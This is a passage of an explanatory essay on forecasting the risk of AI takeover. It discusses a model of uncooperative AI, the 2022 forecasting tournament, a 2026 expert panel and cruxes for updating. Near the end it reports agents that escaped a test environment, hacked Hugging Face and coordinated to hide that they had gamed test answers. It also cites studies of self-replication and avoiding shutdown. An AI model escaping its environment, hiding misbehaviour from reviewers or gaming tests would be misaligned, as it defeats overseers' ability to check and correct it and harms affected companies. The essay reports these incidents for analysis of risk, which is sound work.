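Johnston ultimately wants to build a system that warns of a coming loss of control early enough for people to prevent it, but he doesn't claim to have done so. To test whether observed misbehaviour could serve as a warning signal, he ran the model 900 times, drawing the inputs from ranges. The uncooperative share ended below 10% in 35% of the runs.

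He then divided the runs by whether observed misbehaviour was above today's level when AI labour equalled human labour. Of the runs where it was not above today's level, 60% ended below the line, compared with 29% of the others. When he divided them the same way at the point where AI labour was five times human labour, the figures were 79% and 22%.

For these percentages to average 35%, only about a fifth of the runs must have given the good sign at the earlier point. A good sign is fairly informative, but a bad sign lowers the chance of a safe outcome only from 35% to 29%. Even a good sign can't prove that a run is safe, because for every safe run Johnston found an unsafe one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the safe run's indefinitely.

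The 35% share of safe runs depends heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew self-propagation evenly from 0.85 to 1.35, so uncooperative work had the advantage in 70% of draws, although his central estimate gives neither side an advantage. In 62% of draws, self-propagation was above 1.04, which is enough for takeover if the other inputs have their central values. A forecaster who drew it evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 would find more safe runs without having learned anything new about AI, so the 65% share of unsafe runs is not a 65% probability of losing control.

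A warning also has to arrive in time. Suppose developers need three months to notice a problem and six more to fix it. On the central path, the uncooperative share takes 1.4 years to rise from 6% to 10%, so nine months might be quick enough. But in the fastest quarter of the runs that end above 20%, the share passes 20% within about five months of AI labour equalling human labour, so the repair would come too late.

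EleutherAI recommends keeping old AI systems, the audits used on them and records of the work they did, so that researchers can later measure how much the original audits missed. Developers could also use older systems, whose faults they know better, to build new ones.

### Limitations and objections

The model leaves out how people would respond. If observed misbehaviour rose sharply, companies might move money from building AI to checking it, or governments might intervene. The model also assumes that developers never mistake good behaviour for bad, so it can't estimate the downsides of stricter control. Above 10%, it becomes less reliable because its equations don't include the chance that a large uncooperative group would openly fight the cooperative one or overwhelm its capacity for repairs.

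Leakage stays constant in Johnston's model. In the AI 2027 scenario, a new system is suddenly almost entirely uncooperative, which he represents as leakage of 90%. Developers would then need to be about thirty times as successful at finding and fixing problems to hold the share just above 10%. He thinks leakage would change more than in his model but less than in the scenario. A sudden jump would at least be easier to notice, because observed misbehaviour would rise before the new systems had time to make themselves harder to observe.

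The rate of self-propagation is constant too, although opportunities for it might come and go. When Johnston let both rates fluctuate, the proportion of safe runs fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how violent the fluctuations were. Fluctuations make safe runs less common because a short bad period could cause a permanent loss of control, while a good period wouldn't make people permanently safe.

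Some objections concern the idea of a single share, because people disagree about what counts as uncooperative. A reader suggested that the definition is almost a free choice. Johnston partly agrees and thinks we may have to pick a definition that enough people accept. But he points out that leaving out behaviour that undermines monitoring or spreads would defeat the purpose.

A harder case is a system that behaves well almost all the time but is waiting for a rare chance to gain power. It might misbehave on only a tiny share of its tasks, even if a single instance could do great harm. Johnston replies that waiting for such a chance would itself count as uncooperative, and that cooperative AI, while it remained dominant, would have far more resources for detecting such a system. He considers this reply plausible but not conclusive. It also assumes that cooperative systems start out dominant,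 which the model can't establish.

Other formal models have the same gap between what they calculate and what people want to know. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a race in which a fixed share of labour goes into oversight while AI capability grows explosively. It explicitly assumes that the ratio of oversight to capability measures whether oversight is adequate. A theorem about that ratio can't show how high the ratio must be for people to stay in control.

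### What the model adds to a guess

Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, because they depend heavily on leakage and self-propagation, and the evidence about both is poor. That seems right, since the engineer has no good way to turn a 25% uncooperative share into a probability of takeover, and no reason to think the 25% is accurate to within a factor of ten.

The model is more useful for working out what someone must believe to expect a given outcome. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* observes that arguments often stall on opposing intuitions, with one person expecting advanced AI to defeat safeguards and another expecting it to build better ones. Both can be true, and the equations show how they combine. Someone who expects people to stay in control could believe that leakage is half the central estimate, that misbehaviour will mostly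 remain unable to spread, or that developers will invest much more in monitoring. Researchers can look for evidence on each belief separately.

A model can also show that news has unexpected implications. The model starts with AI speeding up developers by 20%. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project calculated a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. In the model's units, that puts AI labour at 70% of human labour, only about half a doubling from equality, so whatever is going to happen will happen sooner.

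But if the uncooperative share is still 5% and in balance at that stage, leakage must be about 4.9%, not the 6.2% Johnston estimated, because self-propagation now accounts for more of the 5%. The long-run share then falls from 25% to about 17%. Surprisingly, faster automation could therefore be mildly reassuring, but only if misbehaviour hasn't risen in the meantime. Someone should check that it hasn't before taking comfort from this result.

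The engineer can also borrow the early-warning results. Her diagram currently gives a 27% chance that control is hard. If she treats "control is hard" as a run that ends above the 10% line, a bad sign when AI labour equals human labour would raise this to 33%, and a good sign would lower it to 12%. Her overall estimate would then rise from 31% to 35% or fall to 21%. These numbers depend on Johnston's ranges and on a loose equivalence, so she treats them as a rough guide to how strongly to react. She has no measurement of the sign yet, so her estimate stays at 31%.

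## Weighing the estimates of panels and experts

The engineer built her 31% from her own judgements and gave no weight to other people's overall estimates. If most informed forecasters give a far lower figure, she may have missed a mistake that they can see. Someone with no model depends on such estimates even more. They can adopt a panel's figure much as they would a weather forecast, provided the panel answered the question they care about and there is some reason to trust its members' judgement.

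A large panel can look more reliable than it is, because its members influence one another and read the same things. If half of the variance in forecasters' errors comes from sources they all share, such as a popular essay, averaging a hundred of their forecasts is no better than averaging two forecasts whose errors are independent.

### Three ways to combine estimates

Suppose five forecasters put the risk of takeover at one in a million, 1%, 4%, 10% and 60%. Their mean is 15% and their median is 4%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

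(1/999,999 × 1/99 × 1/24 × 1/9 × 3/2)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0093, or about 0.9%.

The same five people's combined estimate is 15%, 4% or 0.9%, depending on the rule used to combine their answers. The rule also greatly affects how much the combined estimate changes when one person revises their answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest rises to 1 in 1,000 | Highest rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15% | 15% | 21% |
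| Median | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.9% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks one of the five has judged the risk correctly but has no idea which. It is the same calculation as averaging over the possible values of an uncertain risk. Its weakness is that a single high answer sets a minimum. If one of the five says 60%, the mean is at least 12%, even if that person misread the question.

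The median protects against misread questions and joke answers, but it ignores how far the other answers are from it. An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if all five forecasters get the same news and triple their odds, their combined odds triple too, so it doesn't matter whether they combine their estimates before or after the news. The median also has this property when the number of forecasters is odd, but the arithmetic mean of the probabilities doesn't. The drawback of the geometric mean is that a single estimate of zero makes the result zero, as with Freitas-Groff's geometric means.

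The geometric mean's sensitivity to tiny probabilities is a serious problem for estimates of AI takeover. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). If a forecaster can't reliably tell one in a million from one in a thousand, their choice between the two shouldn't quadruple the group's estimate. It seems best to look at the mean and the median together and find out why they differ before relying on either.

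### The tournament of 2022

The most ambitious attempt to estimate these risks was the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and finally each team read other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and they wrote more than five million words.

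The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They couldn't do this for 2100, and, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses, nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. So for the later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more if they come close. The organisers could pay these prizes straight away. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

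Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters randomly assigned to predict one another's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on the actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is encouraging, but the method rewards people for knowing what a group believes, so it can't penalise an error that the whole group makes. Such errors are more likely on questions where no one ever gets feedback.

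The table gives the tournament's median forecasts for AI, from Rose Hadshar's write-up with the institute. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years. Extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| AI causes… | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
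| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is eight times as high. The two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts don't simply give higher numbers for everything. Both groups had data on past events for the natural risks, but had to rely on judgement for the AI risks on which they disagreed.

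Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did little to change either side's views, although participants had a financial reason to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect to be embarrassed by the outcome. In support of this, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

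Some participants blame the format. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalls working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls to examine the disagreements properly. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. Better conversations might have helped, but a smaller 2023 project that gave the two sides more time to understand each other also produced little agreement.

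The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them may already have known. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried others were, which would have lowered their scores even if they were right about AI.

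Many participants thought that very capable AI was a long way off. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, so its answers are more useful to a reader who expects AGI soon. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, more than four times the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

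The increase may be misleading, though. According to Hadshar, the follow-up question asked about "human extinction" without specifying that AI had to cause it. In the main tournament, the median estimates for extinction from any cause were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Some respondents may have given their usual answer to that broader question. If so, the assumption about AGI made less difference than it seems.

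### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about AI benchmarks, and on all four AI did better than most participants had expected. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
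|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. For someone with no prior preference between the groups, multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But this assumes that the four surprises were independent, and one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in language models, probably explains most of them. The odds are therefore likely to be closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

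Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Forecasts can also be too high. Epoch AI describes predictions that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach around 90% in 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was about 80%.

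The tournament's results on climate technology suggest that the experts' forecasts may not deserve much extra weight. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated carbon capture, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

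Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is good evidence for combining estimates, at least on questions like these. However, the median still didn't beat extending the current trend.

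The most important result for the long-run questions was that participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about existential risks. That isn't surprising, because the participants most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on the short-run indicators, so those indicators couldn't show which side was right about extinction.

So the Olympiad result is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the tournament's forecasters did. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would kill people or take power from them. A superforecaster who had been wrong only about the arrival date should move from their unconditional estimate of extinction risk towards the one they would give if AGI were coming. For the median superforecaster, that would still mean a risk of about 1% by 2100.

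### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Narayanan rejects probabilities of existential risk from AI, but he advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, as he and Kapoor explain in the October 2026 introduction to their essay on AI as Normal Technology. Their objection doesn't extend to forecasting in general.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

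| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, so AI accounts for most of that risk. The forecasters largely agreed that rapid progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

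None of these figures is a probability of takeover, because AI systems could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and terrorists could use AI to kill that many people without any takeover. To convert one probability into the other, a forecaster needs two more estimates:

P(takeover) = P(catastrophe) × P(takeover given catastrophe) / P(catastrophe given takeover).

The panel's 10% for rapid progress is compatible with quite different probabilities of takeover. If 30% of such catastrophes would involve a takeover, and 80% of takeovers would kill that many people, the 10% implies a takeover probability of just under 4%. If those shares are instead 90% and 30%, it implies 30%.

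The size of the disaster being forecast matters just as much. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In another study, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. These estimates are far higher than the panel's 1% by 2030, but a million deaths or a $100 billion loss was enough to qualify as catastrophic, while the panel's 1% was for a disaster affecting a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people.

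It is also hard to tell whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022. In the tournament, AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The 2026 panel gave 10% even when it assumed rapid progress. Different people answered, so the lower figure may reflect who was on the panel more than any change of mind.

### Forecasts made by AI systems

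AI systems can now produce such estimates too. The AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Harford reports that they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by then at 8.5%. Their figures for AI are broadly in line with the human panel's.

This agreement would be stronger evidence if the AI forecasters had reached their answers independently. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that when researchers showed prediction-market prices to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. No market gives a reliable price for human catastrophe, but AI systems can read what panels and experts have published. They may be repeating those estimates with small adjustments, in which case averaging the AI and human estimates could count the same opinions twice.

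AI forecasters' record on ordinary questions in 2026 is very good. In July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses economic data and questions from prediction platforms. However, the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such contests to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests.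 But he now finds AI forecasters hard to beat, and says they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

These successes may not carry over to takeover, which is a long-run question about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies long-run questions and questions about AI as two areas where forecasting ability is in doubt. Top forecasters, both human and AI, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts count the underestimates since 2022 as one large miss, because different kinds of AI progress tend to go together. Others suspect that forecasters' usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly for AI.

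AI forecasters were also much worse at conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago, which limits their use for questions such as how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help either. The institute's experts say the forecaster then raises its estimates for everything to do with AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

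### Who ends up on the panel

Experts on AI risk could be more worried than other people because they know more, or because worried people are more likely to become experts. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 20%. If 2% of the first group and half of the second go on to specialise in AI risk, and none of them change their estimates, there will be 68 specialists, 18 from the first group and 50 from the second. Their median estimate will be 20%, compared with 1% for the whole profession.

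Something like this probably affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as one of the world's most serious risks. One commenter also suggested that agreeing to spend months arguing about the end of the world was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who accepted may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

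Selection can lower estimates too. Superforecasters qualified by answering questions about the next year or two, where the safest answer is often that little will change. People who expected sudden upheavals were less likely to qualify, including any who would be right about a rare one. Researchers who find AI risk implausible may never read the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. That result fits equally well whether learning about the subject makes people worried or worry makes people learn about it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask researchers for their estimates before and after they studied the arguments.

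Comparing groups with different biases is a better way to correct for selection than ignoring everyone who studies the risk, because those people are the most likely to have noticed relevant evidence. If AI safety researchers, superforecasters and general AI researchers all put a risk above 1%, for example, no single kind of selection easily explains their agreement.

The engineer uses the 2026 panel because it is recent and gives separate figures for slow and rapid progress. She considers the two scenarios equally likely, so she averages their figures and gets a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. She guesses that two-thirds of such catastrophes would involve a takeover and that half of takeovers would kill enough people to count as a catastrophe. Her estimate of the chance of a takeover by 2050 is therefore 0.03 × (2/3) / (1/2), or 4%. This may be too high for her question, since her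 deadline is 2037.

The panel's 4% is far below her 31%. She doesn't adopt that figure outright, because the panel answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic and her conversion is crude. But she can't explain why most of the panel would be so much less worried if her diagram were right. She gives the panel a weight of one-third and her own model two-thirds. The geometric mean of odds would give 17%, but she uses the ordinary mean because she thinks either she or the panel has badly misjudged the situation. This lowers her estimate from 31% to 22%.

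## Testing the estimate and revising it

Before the engineer relies on her 22%, she can check whether it fits her other beliefs and decide which future news should change it.

### Three checks

She first estimates the risk for other deadlines: 10% by 2030 and 23% by 2050. To compare these with 22% by 2037, she calculates the yearly risk in each period, assuming no takeover has happened before the period begins. The risk is 3.5% a year for the three years to 2030 (1 − 0.9^(1/3)), 2% a year for the next seven, and 0.1% a year for the thirteen after that.

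The risk could reasonably fall over time if people learn to control AI, but a fall to 0.1% conflicts with her 15% chance that sufficiently capable AI won't exist before 2037. Her 22% is about a quarter of the 85% chance that it will. Unless she has a reason to think that later AI will be safer, she should apply a similar fraction to the remaining 15%, which could add almost 4 points by 2050. She had added only 1, so she raises her 2050 figure to 25%.

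Next she looks for the input that affects her 22% estimate most. She varies one input at a time over the widest range she finds believable and recalculates the estimate.

| Input | Range | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert panel | None to two-thirds | 31% to 13% |
| Chance that control is hard | 10% to 50% | 15% to 32% |
| Each company's chance of failing if control is easy | 0.2% to 6% | 19% to 29% |
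| Each company's chance of failing if control is hard | 15% to 60% | 17% to 24% |
| Chance that the AI exists before 2037 | 70% to 95% | 19% to 24% |
| Chance of a fast world | 30% to 65% | 20% to 24% |

The third row surprises her. She gave almost no thought to the 2% she put on failure if control is easy, but it affects her estimate more than when AI arrives. The ranking depends on her ranges, as it did in EleutherAI's model, so she should write down why she chose the limits of each range.

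As a last check, she compares the 12% from her first chain of steps with the 31% from her diagram. To explain the gap, she puts the diagram's numbers into the chain one at a time. The diagram's 85% chance that the AI exists raises the chain's estimate to about 15%, and so do its 5 percentage points for other routes. The biggest change comes from the risk of losing control once the AI exists, which the chain put at 15% and the diagram puts at 31%. Using the diagram's figure raises the chain's estimate to 24%.

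Most of the gap therefore comes from that risk, because the diagram includes five companies. Each has only an 11% chance of disaster, but a disaster at any of them counts as a takeover. If the other companies' systems could contain a rogue system half the time, the diagram would give 18% and her combined estimate would fall to 13%. She keeps the 22% because she had meant to count only disasters that nobody could reverse. But she isn't sure she had considered help from the other companies, so she should read about that next.

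Methods can also agree for bad reasons, such as sharing an assumption. Her count of past cases gave 11%, close to the chain's 12%, but she had multiplied both by the same 70% chance that the AI would exist.

### Choosing nearer questions

These checks can't show whether 22% is right, and she won't learn the answer until 2037. In the meantime, she can watch for events that are more likely if a takeover is coming than if it isn't.

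Suppose a forecaster puts takeover at 10%. He thinks a certain sign has an 80% chance of appearing by 2029 if a takeover is coming, and a 40% chance if not. Of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 are heading for takeover and 80 of those show the sign. So do 360 of the other 900. If he sees the sign, his estimate should rise to 80/440, or 18%. If he doesn't, it should fall to 20/560, or 3.6%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is still 10%:

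0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6% = 10%.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute measure how informative such a sign is by its value of information. For a sign S and a takeover T, this is

V = P(S) × D(P(T given S), P(T)) + P(not S) × D(P(T given not S), P(T)),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is a measure of how far a belief has moved from p to q. Here V is 0.44 × 0.0307 + 0.56 × 0.0298, or 0.030. Learning for certain whether a takeover will happen would be worth 0.325, so the sign provides about 9% of the maximum. An event that would terrify everyone but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening scores close to zero.

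In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to test a way of finding good questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about human extinction from AI by 2100. Each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate, and could then name further events that would matter if the first ones happened. Each person's answers formed a branching tree. The researchers turned the trees into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how it would change their view.

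The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The improvement is large, but the platform questions were a low standard because people don't choose them for what they reveal about extinction. The best one provided only 0.28% of the maximum.

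The best question from the interviews, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, provided 6.3%. It is of limited use as a warning because people would have to die first. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems will have taken away many people's access to basic parts of civic life, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. That question would give more notice. Only eight people rated the questions, and all were fairly sceptical about AI risk, so the exact ranking is not very reliable.

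### Two camps look for a common test

In April and May 2023, the Institute applied the same approach to a disagreement about AI risk, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks, the participants debated in an online forum and held one-to-one calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

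The estimates gave the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years. It therefore excluded many possible AI takeovers.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because the public and governments had reacted to GPT-4 more seriously than they had expected.

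Each side could summarise most of the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they kept disagreeing. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics' description of the worried group's case left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith's six steps.

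The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The one that most reduced the disagreement between the two sides was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild.

Resolving even this crux would close very little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a worried participant at 22.9% and a sceptic at 0.2%. The worried participant would move to 30.5% after a yes and 19.4% after a no, while the sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way. A yes would therefore widen the gap from 22.7 points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Both thought a no more likely, so they could expect to end up slightly closer. On Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic scale, resolving the crux would remove about 5% of the disagreement, or 1.2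 points.

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, which people often discuss, wouldn't change the median member's estimate in either group.

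Events before 2030 explain so little of the groups' disagreement partly because the groups expect danger at different times. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable for most people within the next thousand years.

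The yearly-risk check makes the difference in timing clearer. The worried group's medians for these outcomes imply a risk of about 0.6% a year until 2100 and 0.05% a year in the following century. The sceptics' imply 0.10% and then 0.14%. (These are only rough, because medians from different people needn't fit together. The sceptics' add up to 110%.)

### The cruxes since 2023

Several of the questions have since resolved or nearly resolved. The table lists the worried group's median first and the sceptics' second. Their starting estimates of the probability of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%, respectively.

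| Event by 2030 | Chance given in 2023 | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Happened |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.20% | Close |
| AI shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15% / 5% | 18% / 0.22% | Arguable |
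| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | Arguable |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities above | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Partly shown |

The mathematics question included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with the company's AI in November 2026. Both groups had thought this kind of success unlikely, but neither expected it to change their estimate much. AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters by mid-2026, but the forecasting question requires them to win a specific contest of 100 questions.

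The evidence on deception and shutdown comes mainly from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been breaking into systems unnoticed for two months. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and spent days building a way to hide that they had worked out how to generate the test answers.

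That could count as sustained deception, or it could show that nobody was looking closely. Rein's METR article *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) supports the second reading. It describes current AI systems as still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, because the recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in logs and reasoning records. OpenAI paused the training of new models in late September after a series of such incidents, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*. But that pause isn't clearly an attempt to disable an existing model.

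In 2025, a yes answer to the METR question seemed far off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) noted that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks lasting a little over two hours, while autonomous replication would probably require completing tasks lasting weeks. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had demonstrated AI models breaking into computers and copying themselves, and the copies doing the same.

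That was a test, however, and a yes requires all three abilities in real or near-real conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", because the two relevant studies had conflicting results, and the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". These ratings describe the quality of the evidence and aren't probabilities. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

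The question is still open, but a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance in 2023 should probably give it much more now. If they now give a yes a 30% chance and keep their old conditional figures, that change alone raises their estimate of catastrophe to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or 0.37%, more than three times the original. They shouldn't simply add similar increases for the other questions, because the same advances in AI may account for several of them, and the organisers didn't ask how combinations of answers would change participants' estimates.

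A sceptic might also reply that the 2026 incidents are milder than they had imagined. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this problem. When people imagine a forecasting question resolving yes, those who expect AI to be dangerous picture an alarming outcome, while sceptics picture one that barely meets the wording. One sceptic warned that AI might have the three abilities only in a very weak form.

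### Expecting to be more worried later

One participant, who had put the probability of catastrophe at one in a hundred million, wondered how likely that estimate was to change over the next seven years. They put the chance at about 50% and thought the change would almost certainly be upwards. They concluded that the estimate was too low and multiplied it by ten.

In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith describes people becoming much more worried each time a better AI system came out, even when they had expected the improvement. He argues that if they could foresee both the system and their reaction to it, they should have been more worried already.

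The direction of a change can be predictable. In the example with the 10% estimate, there is a 56% chance that the sign won't appear and the estimate will fall. But the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance, so the forecaster can't expect the later estimate to average 15% and still say 10% today.

Carlsmith's example was GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% because nothing feels alarming yet, they are ignoring how they already expect they would probably react to GPT-6.

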